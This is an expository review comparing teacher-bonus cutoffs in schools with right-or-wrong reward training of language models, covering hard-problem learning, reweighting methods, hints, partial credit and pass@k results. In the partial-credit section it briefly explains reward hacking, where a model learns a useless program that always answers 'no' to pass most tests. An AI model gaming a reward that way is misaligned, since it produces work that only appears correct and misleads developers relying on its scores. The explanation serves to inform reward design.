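Yet the favored students don't seem to have learned more, since the simpler schemes had no significant effect on anyone. A teacher's attention is therefore an imperfect guide to who gains, which is a reason for caution about case studies that observed triage but didn't measure learning.

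### Percentile pay alongside a pass-fail exam in Uganda

In Uganda, researchers added percentile pay to a system that already had a strong pass-fail reward. At the end of seventh grade, students must pass a national exam to enter secondary school. The government publishes each school's results, and officials often punish schools where many students fail. In a 2018 draft, Gilligan and colleagues describe a district that demoted 11 head teachers for this reason.

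A school can protect its record by keeping weak students from taking the exam. One head teacher in Uganda, whose school had 104 students in sixth grade and 51 in seventh, told the researchers that she had to "narrow the bridge" between the two grades. Texas schools removed some low scorers from their ratings by reclassifying them, but Ugandan students who leave before the exam may lose the rest of their schooling.

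*Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2016 trial that offered percentile pay to sixth-grade math teachers in half of 302 rural schools. Teachers could earn up to 20,000 shillings (about $6) per student, depending on how the student ranked among students with similar starting scores. A student who did better than 70 percent of that group would earn the teacher about 14,000 shillings. Teachers earned nothing for absent students, so they had a direct reason to keep students in school.

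A year after the bonuses ended, 60 percent of the students in the bonus schools were still attending, compared with 56 percent in the others. Math scores did not rise overall, and students did not become significantly more likely to pass the national exam, according to the 2018 draft.

The benefits were concentrated in schools that had sixth-grade math textbooks, where attendance rose from 57 to 64 percent. J-PAL's summary, *Leveraging Teacher Incentives to Improve Student Performance and Reduce Dropout in Uganda*, reports that stronger students in these schools also scored 0.186 standard deviations higher on questions like those in the books. Weaker students' scores didn't rise significantly. Neither attendance nor scores improved in schools without the books, even though teachers there also spent more time grading.

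The researchers had tried to make sure that weak students counted by including questions from every grade from first to sixth on the test and telling the teachers so. But at the start of sixth grade, students in the bottom quarter got fewer than half of the first- and second-grade questions right. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that a sixth-grade textbook may be of little use to a child that far behind.

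When students far below a pass mark gain nothing, the cutoff may not be the cause. In Uganda, percentile pay let a teacher earn as much from a weak student as from a strong one, but the weak students still didn't measurably improve in math. Such pay can remove the incentive to neglect them, but it doesn't provide lessons or books at their level.

The role of textbooks is less certain than the effect on attendance, because the researchers didn't randomly assign books to schools. Schools with books may also have had better leadership or more committed parents.

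### No trial has isolated a single cutoff

None of these trials paid any group of teachers based on one cutoff for each student, the arrangement most like a proficiency count. No later trial appears to have compared that arrangement with one without a cutoff. Earlier research on bonuses tied to targets doesn't make this comparison either. Loyalka and colleagues cite a New York City program that paid schools for meeting performance targets and didn't significantly raise achievement, but its targets applied to whole schools, not individual students.

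The closest substitute is the first phase of the Tanzanian program, in 2013 and 2014. It randomly assigned 140 of 350 schools to a bonus with a single threshold, and half of those schools also received grants. According to RISE, a teacher earned nothing for a student unless the student passed a whole set of skills. If a child learned to add but still couldn't subtract, the teacher got no bonus for that child, whereas the later scheme would have paid for the addition. The single-threshold bonus raised scores on the bonus test but had no statistically significant effect on the research test.

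The later scheme may have had better results on the research test because several cutoffs work better than one. But the two schemes ran in different years, and teachers may have come to trust that the bonuses would arrive. Of the 180 schools in the later trial, 140 had already been in the single-threshold scheme. In the other 40, neither new scheme showed a gain on the bonus test in the second year, but these estimates are very imprecise because each bonus group had only ten such schools.

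## Training experiments that vary task difficulty or the reward

Researchers have trained copies of the same language model on tasks of different difficulty or with different rewards. The models usually improved fastest on tasks they solved some of the time at the start of training. They improved more slowly on hard tasks, but they did improve on many of them, and none of these experiments showed that right-or-wrong rewards made a model worse at hard tasks. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

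### How fast easy and hard problems improve

Some hard problems seemed at first not to improve at all. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models on math problems with GRPO. They called a problem easy if the model solved it in at least 10 percent of its attempts before training, and hard otherwise. A hard problem was "unlearnable" if the model found at least one right answer during training but solved it in fewer than 10 percent of 32 attempts at the end. Hard problems that improved steadily were "learnable". To reduce the role of chance, they trained each model three times and kept only the problems that got the same label every time.

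For the smallest model, 30 percent of the hard problems were unlearnable and 26 percent were learnable. For another 24 percent, the model found no right answer in at least one of the three runs.

A group of attempts gives no training signal when every attempt fails. This can explain why a model doesn't improve on problems it never solves, but the model in Chen and colleagues' experiments had solved the unlearnable problems and received rewards for them. They replayed earlier correct answers so that every group of eight contained exactly one, but the model still improved more on the learnable problems. Using groups of 64 attempts didn't close the gap, and neither did supervised training on correct solutions from another source.

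They concluded that the trouble lay in how the model represents these problems. Its right answers often contained incoherent or mistaken steps, and the updates that made those answers more probable had little in common with the updates for other problems. If a model reaches the right number by a lucky guess, rewarding it mostly teaches it to guess that number again. In longer runs, accuracy on some unlearnable problems suddenly rose, but accuracy on new problems fell at the same time, as one would expect if the model was memorizing answers.

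In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same 0.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it five times on 1,023 math problems, with eight attempts per group, and tracked the problems that Chen and colleagues had labeled. In the table of results, the rises in pass rate come from their main run, and the last two columns are averages over all five runs.

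| Label | Problems | Rise in pass rate per 100 steps | Share of groups that were silent | Mixed groups per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 586 | 0.38 | 21% | 5.3 |
| Learnable | 159 | 0.11 | 53% | 3.1 |
| Unlearnable | 156 | 0.04 | 68% | 2.1 |

So the unlearnable problems did improve, at roughly a third of the rate of the learnable ones. Chakma and colleagues also tested the model 256 times on each of these problems, both before training and after 120 steps. The average pass rate rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in every run. That is more than twice the rise implied by the slope in the table, perhaps because much of the improvement came early. Some of these problems must therefore have ended above the 10 percent cutoff that defined them as unlearnable. However, this was not an exact repeat of the original experiment, because the model could write only about a fifth as much per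 answer and the training batches were smaller.

The label "easy" is misleading, because the typical easy problem in a sample of these problems was borderline, with a starting pass rate of about a third (65 right answers in 200 attempts). The typical unlearnable problem started with 8 in 200. The results therefore support the claim that gains are largest for borderline cases, but count against the claim that cases far below the threshold gain nothing. They provide little evidence about the very hardest problems, because the labels leave out any problem for which a run produced no right answer.

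Silent groups explain only part of the difference between the two kinds of hard problem. If all mixed groups had been equally useful, the learnable problems would have improved about 1.5 times as fast as the unlearnable ones, but they improved 2.7 times as fast. Thirty-five of the unlearnable problems improved slowly even though they had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem.

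The explanation based on the model's representations is also weaker than it first appeared. Chen and colleagues averaged the gradients of each problem's right answers. Hard problems have fewer right answers, so their average gradients are noisier and look less alike. In the new data, easy problems' gradients were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable problems. When Chakma and colleagues used 11 right answers for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5. The cause of the remaining difference is unknown.

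### Why a few attempts can't identify the hard problems

Training programs commonly make 8 or 16 attempts at a task, which is too few to tell whether its true pass rate is below 10 percent. With eight attempts, the measured pass rate is below 10 percent only if the model fails every time. This happens 66 percent of the time for a task with a true pass rate of 5 percent, and 27 percent of the time for a task with a true pass rate of 15 percent. With 128 attempts, the measured rate is below 10 percent about 99 percent of the time for the first task and 4 percent of the time for the second.

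To measure how much this matters, Chakma and colleagues compared the lists of hard problems that two separate evaluations of the same model would produce. They measured agreement by dividing the number of problems on both lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. They estimated that agreement would be 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem, 0.73 with 16, 0.80 with about 40, and 0.90 with about 242. They then checked the method by predicting the agreement for 40 and 64 attempts before running them, and both results fell within the predicted range.

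Researchers can try to remove the noise by repeating the training and keeping only problems that always get the same label, but this also changes which problems are left. Chakma and colleagues started from 292 problems with measured pass rates of at most 10 percent. Each of their five runs labeled between 145 and 150 of these as unlearnable. The original rule, which drops a problem if any run finds no right answer to it, left 74 problems. Dropping a problem only if all five runs found no right answer left 228.

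A model may be able to solve a problem even if it never answered it correctly during training. The original rule removed 218 problems for this reason, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts. Many claims about what happens to "impossible" tasks may therefore be partly about tasks with pass rates of 1 or 2 percent.

### When the hardest level improves most

In an experiment with calculus problems, accuracy rose most at the hardest level, which seems to contradict the pattern. In *VERIFY-RL*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to differentiate functions. They sorted the problems into five levels by how many functions were nested, from x² at the first level to expressions such as sin(cos(tan(x²))) at the fourth and deeper nesting at the fifth. Training began with the easy levels and added the harder ones in turn. The table shows one model's accuracy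 before training, after six rounds, and after all ten.

| Level | Before training | After round 6 | After round 10 | Total gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 88% | 90% | 90% | 2 |
| 2 | 62% | 80% | 82% | 20 |
| 3 | 55% | 76% | 80% | 25 |
| 4 | 48% | 69% | 78% | 30 |
| 5 (hardest) | 32% | 51% | 68% | 36 |

But the hardest level was not far below the cutoff. This model already solved 32 percent of the problems at that level, and the other three models in the study solved 36 to 48 percent. These pass rates are borderline, whereas the theory concerns problems that a model almost never solves. The easiest level had the most extreme pass rate and gained least, although it had only 12 points left to gain.

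The exact figures are imprecise because the test had only 20 problems per level. Also, 32 percent of 20 isn't a whole number, so the accuracies must be averages over several attempts or contain a mistake. An average of 32 percent could also combine problems the model always solved with problems it never solved.

The third column of the table shows that accuracy on the hardest level rose from 32 to 51 percent before problems from that level entered training in the seventh round. Practice on simpler functions had helped with the deeper ones. When Qasim and colleagues presented the same problems in random order, overall accuracy reached 70 percent instead of 80, and the largest shortfall, 16 points, was on the hardest level.

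### How easier tasks bring harder ones within reach

Tasks may not need a planned order if their difficulty rises smoothly. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* how a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks can progress from the easy ones to the hard ones on its own.

Their model, a much simplified language model, performs tasks with L steps. It starts in some state, such as a position on a dial, and must change that state by applying a list of L instructions one at a time. It gets a reward of 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. The model can already carry out any single instruction almost perfectly, but it has to learn to find the right instruction in the list at each step.

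To get the final state right, the model must usually get every step right. If its chance of getting one step right is Δ, its pass rate on an L-step task is roughly Δ to the power L. Huang and colleagues show that the strength of the update is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is close to zero when the model almost always fails the task, and the second is close to zero when the model has mastered the steps. The table shows the pass rates that three values of Δ would give.

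| Chance of getting one step right | 5 steps | 15 steps | 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 70% |

A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time learns mainly from the 5-step tasks. That practice improves every step, and by the time per-step accuracy (Δ) reaches 0.90, the 15-step tasks are borderline too. The 35-step tasks become borderline only at a much higher Δ, when the model gets nearly all the 5-step tasks right and learns little more from them. This account slightly simplifies the theory, because a longer list also makes the right instruction harder to find, so the real gap between short and long tasks is wider.

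The main theorems compare mixtures of tasks in which each length is R times the one before. After the model masters one length, succeeding 99 percent of the time, there is a wait before its success rate on the next length reaches 1 percent. If R is moderate, the wait is relatively short because the model improves on both lengths together for a while. If R is very large, the wait is much longer, and the difference between the two waits grows with the number of possible states. In both cases, success on the new length then climbs quickly from 1 to 99 percent. Anyone who stopped training during a long wait would wrongly conclude that the model could not learn the harder tasks.

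Huang and colleagues tested this with a small model and 96 states. When they trained it on tasks of a single length, it learned 5-step tasks almost perfectly but made almost no progress on 15-step or 45-step tasks. When they mixed tasks of 5, 15 and 45 steps, it improved on each length in turn, with only short delays between them. With a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, success on the longer tasks stayed near zero throughout.

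A similar pattern appeared when real language models learned to multiply. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers got more than 90 percent of its products right within 100 steps. The same model trained only on five-digit numbers got none right in 1,000 steps. When the training mixture had small gaps in difficulty, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the one before. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, there were long delays between these rises, and accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero. The mixture of every length did better even though nine-digit numbers made up only about a seventh of it, compared with a third of the mixture with larger gaps.

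A model can therefore improve a great deal on tasks far below the threshold, as long as the training set also contains tasks in between. Schools have no exact equivalent, because students don't share one set of skills the way a model's tasks share its parameters. Even in a class with students at every level, helping the borderline ones may not help the weakest.

In the theory, hard tasks differ from easy ones only in length. Huang and colleagues point out that a hard problem may also require knowledge that easy problems don't, in which case progress on easier tasks would help little. This might be true of some of the unlearnable problems, whose gradients had little in common with those of other problems, but nobody has tested whether adding intermediate problems would make them learnable. Chen and colleagues did try presenting tasks in order of difficulty and adding varied versions of the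 problems. Neither brought the gradients of unlearnable problems closer to those of the others, but more extensive training before reinforcement learning did.

### Training on only some levels of difficulty

In the multiplication experiments, Huang and colleagues also tested each model on number lengths outside its training. Training the smaller model on three or four digits improved its accuracy on neighboring lengths, while training on five digits produced no improvement. Training a stronger 4-billion-parameter model on four, five or six digits improved its accuracy on numbers as short as three digits and as long as nine, though accuracy dropped sharply on much longer ones. The best length to train on therefore depended on what the model could already do.

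Huang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that suggests the same thing. Training helped most when it used problems just beyond what the model could already do, and it stalled early with problems at other levels of difficulty.

Chakma and colleagues ran the reverse test by removing hard problems from the training set. They trained five models on each of five sets of problems, always for 120 steps with the same batch size, and tested them on problems that were in none of the sets.

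| Training set | Accuracy on 500 new problems | Accuracy on 2,000 other new problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,023 problems | 31.40% | 45.06% |
| Without 218 that every run marked as hard | 31.20% | 44.99% |
| Without 218 chosen at random | 31.21% | 44.74% |
| Without 404 that at least one run marked as hard | 30.95% | 44.98% |
| Without 404 chosen at random | 30.83% | 44.48% |

Removing the 404 hardest problems, two-fifths of the set, made almost no difference to accuracy. Removing the same number at random lowered accuracy by about half a point on both tests. The hard problems seem to have contributed less than average problems did, as one would expect if most of their groups gave no training signal.

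But the test measured average accuracy, which wouldn't show whether training without hard problems made a model slightly worse on new hard problems and slightly better on new borderline ones. The experiment was also too small to detect differences of less than about half a point, and 120 steps may be too few for the model to start solving hard problems and learning from them.

### Replaying borderline tasks

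Developers who accept that borderline tasks teach the most can train on them more often. Baroian and Berger tested a method that keeps a list of tasks with recent pass rates between 25 and 75 percent. Up to three-quarters of each batch comes from this list, starting with the tasks whose pass rates are closest to 50 percent, and the rest comes from the whole collection. The program waits ten steps before reusing a task and repeats each task at most 15 times. It always generates new attempts instead of reusing old answers.

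Baroian and Berger tested replay on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over six math tests. Replay reduced the number of silent groups, and accuracy rose faster at first but then leveled off and ended about the same as with ordinary training. They attribute the leveling off to settings that repeated tasks too aggressively. Replay needs no extra attempts, because it uses pass rates recorded in earlier steps, so its benefit is a saving in computing time. The saving was greatest when the training set was hard for the model, because ordinary training then wastes more attempts on tasks that the model always fails.

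Measuring difficulty more carefully doesn't seem to help much. Chakma and colleagues tested a version of replay that kept attempting each task until its difficulty label was reasonably certain. This version used 37 percent fewer attempts than a fixed 32 per task and put fewer tasks in the wrong category, but accuracy changed by less than 0.8 points. Unreliable labels matter more to a researcher studying particular hard tasks than to a developer who only needs a good mixture of tasks.

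Weighting can achieve a similar effect without changing which tasks the program draws. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu and colleagues worked with self-distillation, in which the model is given feedback such as a correct solution and then acts as its own teacher, correcting its first attempt piece by piece. Self-distillation gives about equal weight to every question, however often the model solves it. When they multiplied each question's contribution by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that question, average accuracy on science questions and tool use rose by 3.2 points for one model and 1.8 for another. GRPO has this same weight built in. The weight is zero for questions the model always failed, so average accuracy rose even though training no longer used the teacher's corrections on those questions.

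### Giving hard tasks more weight

The opposite remedy is to enlarge the small updates that hard tasks receive. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tests several rules that favor tasks with low pass rates. The simplest multiplies the contrast between right and wrong answers by 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. If one of 16 attempts is right, the multiplier is 0.94, compared with 0.24 under GRPO. If half are right, it is 0.5 under both methods, and if 15 of 16 are right, it is only 0.06 under the new rule. When every attempt is wrong, the new rule also lowers the probability of each answer, whereas GRPO makes no update.

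The benefit depended on the model's accuracy before training. A 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved only 2.5 percent of a set of arithmetic puzzles reached about 80 percent with the new rules and 74 percent with GRPO and similar methods. All the methods did about equally well for the first 150 to 200 steps. After that, the model stopped improving with the older methods but kept improving with the new rules, and many puzzles with low pass rates were still left to learn from. A second model that started below 2 percent on school math problems also did better with the new rules. Two models that had already learned to reason from worked examples started at 30 and 40 percent, and they did equally well with the new rules and the older methods.

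A closely related rule produced much smaller gains. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a share of the group's weight that grows exponentially with its reward. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weight favors right answers. The researchers compared this rule with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | SoftmaxGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
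| GSM8K (school math problems) | 23.0% | 73.5% | 75.8% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 2.0% | 57.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepMath (harder math) | 30.0% | 50.9% | 51.8% |

On the school problems, tasks with pass rates of 90 percent or more received 10 percent of the update under the new rule, down from 36 percent. Most of the difference went to borderline tasks, and the share for tasks with pass rates below 20 percent rose only from 5 to 7 percent. The improvement may therefore have come more from training less on tasks the model had nearly mastered than from training more on tasks it usually failed.

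The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. At the low temperature that Hernandez and colleagues used for the first two tests, SoftmaxGRPO gives the answers in a mixed group almost exactly the same advantages as the 1 − p rule. If one answer in eight is right, for instance, both rules give it an advantage of 7 and each wrong answer −1. Yet on arithmetic puzzles with similarly low starting pass rates, the gain over GRPO was 6 points in one study and 0.4 in the other. This may be because SoftmaxGRPO ignores all-wrong groups while the 1 − p rule uses them. But the studies also used models of different sizes and different training settings, so the comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

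### Learning from silent groups

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups whose answers all get the same reward are worth using. Their "Sign advantage" gives every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer an advantage of −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Even an all-wrong group then produces an update, which shifts probability from its answers to others, including right ones.

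They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school math problems for 200 steps and compared Sign with a method that calculates advantages as GRPO does.

| Attempts per group | Group comparison | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5 percent, so it improved little under the usual method with groups of four, scoring between 27 and 31 percent across runs. In one of these runs, 69 percent of the groups were silent. Sign raised accuracy by 45 points without any additional attempts, but its results varied much more from run to run, from 65 to 90 percent with groups of four. Doubling the group size helped the usual method even more than switching to Sign did, and Sign then added only 4 points.

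Sign is unlikely to help much on the hardest tasks. Averaged over many groups, its update is twice the slope of the pass rate, which is close to zero for tasks that the model almost never solves. In the one-parameter example, a task with a pass rate of 0.001 receives an average update of 0.0020 from Sign and 0.0017 from GRPO with groups of four. The model can learn from an all-wrong group what to avoid, but that is little help in finding the right answer when nearly every possible answer is wrong.

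Nie and colleagues argue that the number of groups that produce any update matters, not the average size of the updates. That might explain the result, but so might a simpler problem with answer format. The model's initial score of 25.5 percent on school math is surprisingly low for its size, especially since it passed 80 percent after a short period of training. It may have known how to solve many of the problems but written its answers in a form that the checker rejected. Penalizing every rejected answer would quickly correct this habit. The gain would be real, but it would be weak evidence about problems whose mathematics is hard.

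### Hints

Another approach temporarily makes a hard task easier by showing the model the first part of a correct solution, which leaves it fewer steps to get right. In the example with 35 steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has a pass rate of 2.5 percent. If the program supplies the first 30 steps, the pass rate rises to 59 percent, and the task produces mostly mixed groups instead of mostly silent ones. Huang and colleagues describe two methods of this kind, POPE and PrefixRL, as ways to reduce a problem's effective difficulty.

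Unlike reweighting, hints require someone to supply at least part of a correct solution. The model also has to learn to do without them. Practice on the last five steps helps with the first 30 only if both call for the same skills, as they do in Huang and colleagues' theory. Chen and colleagues tried supervised training on complete correct solutions, which give more help than a hint, but the unlearnable problems still lagged behind. Some difficulties may therefore persist even when the model sees plenty of correct reasoning.

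### Partial credit

These remedies all keep the right-or-wrong reward. Partial credit replaces it with a score that can also distinguish between wrong answers. Suppose a good answer must meet ten criteria, and the model meets each one independently 60 percent of the time. It meets all ten only 0.6 percent of the time, so under a pass-fail reward, every answer fails in 95 percent of its groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from those groups. If the reward is instead the share of criteria met, almost every group will contain answers with different scores, which the model can learn from. Partial credit works much like the Tanzanian bonus for each skill, which replaced one distant cutoff with several nearer ones.

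Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, applied this idea to questions about heart problems. For a question about chest pain, an answer might earn two points for advising an immediate emergency evaluation, two for saying to call emergency services, and one for mentioning warning signs. A larger language model judged the answer on each criterion separately, and a formula combined the results into one reward. On 500 new questions, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 36 to 50 percent, close to that of a 120-billion-parameter model.

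That comparison is with the model before any training, and the training included a supervised stage as well as the rewards. It shows that a model can learn from partial credit, but not that it learns more than from a pass-fail reward. Qasim and colleagues compared the two directly in their calculus experiment. Small bonuses for correct intermediate steps raised overall accuracy by 0.4 points, and adding bonuses for naming the right rule and using the solutions of simpler problems brought the total gain to 1 point. With 100 test problems, differences this small could easily be chance. Partial credit could also add little there, because the model already solved at least 32 percent of the problems at every level.

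A model can earn partial credit without getting any closer to a right answer. Suppose a task asks for a program that decides whether a number is prime, and 80 of the 100 tests use numbers that aren't. A program that always answers "no" passes 80 tests, while a real attempt with a mistake in it might pass only 60. If the reward is the share of tests passed, training makes the model more likely to write the useless program and less likely to write the promising one. If the reward requires passing every test, both programs get nothing, so training favors neither. Developers can reduce the problem by balancing the tests, but they have to anticipate each such shortcut.

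Hernandez and colleagues' experiments show how much harm a poorly chosen graded reward can do. They trained the same model with two different rewards. One was the usual right-or-wrong check, and the other scored how closely an answer's text resembled a reference answer. A wrong answer can look much like the right one, so the similarity score often rewarded wrong answers.

| Test | GRPO, right or wrong | GRPO, similarity | SoftmaxGRPO, right or wrong | SoftmaxGRPO, similarity |
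|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| Countdown | 57.7% | 45.1% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| DeepMath | 50.9% | 38.5% | 51.8% | 39.7% |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward gave better results in every comparison, by 5 to 13 points. This was true even on Countdown, where the untrained model solved only 2 percent of the puzzles, so most early groups must have provided no training signal. Similarity to a reference answer is a cruder measure than the share of tests passed or criteria met, so this isn't evidence against partial credit in general. But it shows that a model can learn less from a reward that leaves few groups without a signal than from an accurate one that leaves many.

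## Which problems language models solve after right-or-wrong training

A language model can score higher after RLVR because it solves new problems, or because it succeeds more often on problems it already solved some of the time. An average score doesn't show which. To tell them apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training and compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem with pass rate p,

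pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table gives a made-up example with three problems.

| Problem | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 19% | 43% | 97% | 67% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves far more problems than the untrained one. With 256 attempts it solves fewer, because both models are almost certain to solve A and B at least once, and only the untrained model ever solves C. A lead that disappears as the number of attempts, k, grows therefore suggests that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. If training had made new problems solvable, the trained model would stay ahead at large k, unless it had lost the ability to solve as many others.

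### Curves that cross

The debate over what RLVR adds began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but the starting models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

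With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in a school mathematics dataset. The starting model solved 25 of these problems and had at least one sound solution to 24. The trained model also solved 25 and had a sound solution to 23. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain much of the result on these problems.

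Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its starting model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

However, two curves can cross on a graph by chance. The values of pass@k for neighboring k come from the same attempts at the same problems, so an unlucky choice of problems can shift a whole stretch of the curve. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) required evidence that the trained model was ahead at one k and behind at a larger one, after accounting for the test's examination of every k. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with the limits on answer length common in earlier work. Only one met the requirement,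 and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested.

A second test used 1,060 competition problems, a much higher length limit and 128 attempts per problem. The table shows the change from the starting model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Parameters | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
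| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The losses of the two smaller models are too large to be due to chance, while neither larger model shows a clear loss. Chen Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in four ways. All four versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. So the crossing is real in some models but isn't a general law of RLVR.

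### Finishing, reliability and reach

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training and testing both limit how many tokens an answer may use, and an answer that runs out usually counts as wrong. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, accounted for this limit when comparing 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models. All 20 started from models that already wrote out long chains of reasoning.

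Each model attempted every problem eight times. Yang then divided the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the part that comes from answering before the tokens run out. Reliability is the part that comes from finished answers being right more often. Reach is the part that comes from problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong.

Suppose there are ten problems, and the starting model finishes all eight attempts at the tenth but never gets it right.

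| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at problems 1 to 9 | 72 | 72 |
| Finished | 36 | 54 |
| Right | 18 | 36 |
| Right answers to problem 10, out of 8 | 0 | 2 |

After training, the model's right answers rise from 18 to 38 out of 80, so pass@1 rises from 22.5 to 47.5 percent. On the first nine problems, the trained model finishes 18 more attempts than the starting model. Two-thirds of its finished attempts are right, so the extra finished attempts add 12 right answers, or 15 percentage points. On the 36 attempts that the starting model would also have finished, accuracy rises from one-half to two-thirds. This gain in reliability adds six right answers, or 7.5 points. The trained model also gets two right answers on the tenth problem, and this gain in reach adds 2.5 points.

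A model can easily fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves, so some apparent reach is luck. To allow for this, Yang subtracts the same quantity calculated with the two models swapped. If the trained model fails all eight attempts at one of the first nine problems and the starting model solves it once, reach falls by 1.25 points and reliability rises by 1.25, so the total stays at 25.

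In the real data, reach added at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. On the main physics set, with each model tested at about its training token limit, reliability added an average of 2.6 points, finishing added 1.7 and reach added 0.3.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which a trained model had solved a physics problem that its starting model had got wrong in eight completed attempts. For 121 of them, the starting model made 56 more attempts at each problem and solved 87 of the problems. In another 22 cases, the difference between the models disappeared when both answered again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, such as its units, which left three. Yang read the other 23 cases without running further attempts and found two more, so a difference remained in five of the 144 cases, or 3.5 percent.

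Even the gains in reliability seem to come mostly from steps the starting model could already produce. Shan Yang randomly sampled 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. On 12 of them, the right and wrong answers differed only in form or grading. On 26 of the other 28, a language model read the answers and identified the step that made the trained model's answer right. Every one of those steps also appeared in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model's wrong answers included the step but didn't carry it through.

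Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They had a starting model write most of each answer and used the trained model's token only where the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was about 4 percent of the time. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in pass@1 on 120 competition problems. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to recover 35 percent of the gain. The borrowed tokens may still carry something the starting model had not learned, but it can evidently write most of a correct answer when given a few of the trained model's tokens.

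### The token limit is also a cutoff

Under a limit of 8,000 tokens, an answer that needs 8,001 earns nothing, the same as one that needs 80,000. The limit works much like the four-hour target in an emergency department. RLVR then has two cutoffs, because an answer must be both correct and within the limit. When many attempts run out of tokens, a model can raise its reward just by writing less.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in whether models finished their answers accounted for 82 percent of the change in score across the 20 models, counting both gains and losses. The share was 71 percent in physics and 92 percent on MATH-500, a common mathematics test on which most finished answers were already right.

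Giving the starting model more tokens closed most of its gap with the trained model. Shan Yang used half of the attempts to pick problems on which the trained model finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, then compared the two models' scores on the other half. The trained model got 68 percent right and the starting model 44 percent, but the starting model got 80 percent with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked at 8,000 tokens, more tokens raised the starting model from 38 to 59 percent, compared with 65 percent for the trained model.

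The next table shows results for five of the models on physics problems at about their own training limits. Changes are in percentage points, and the parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Trained model | Token limit | Attempts finished, before and after | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45%, 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
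| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94%, 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24,000 | 98%, 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98%, 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Polaris-1.7B | 48,000 | 99%, 90% | −2.7 | +2.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

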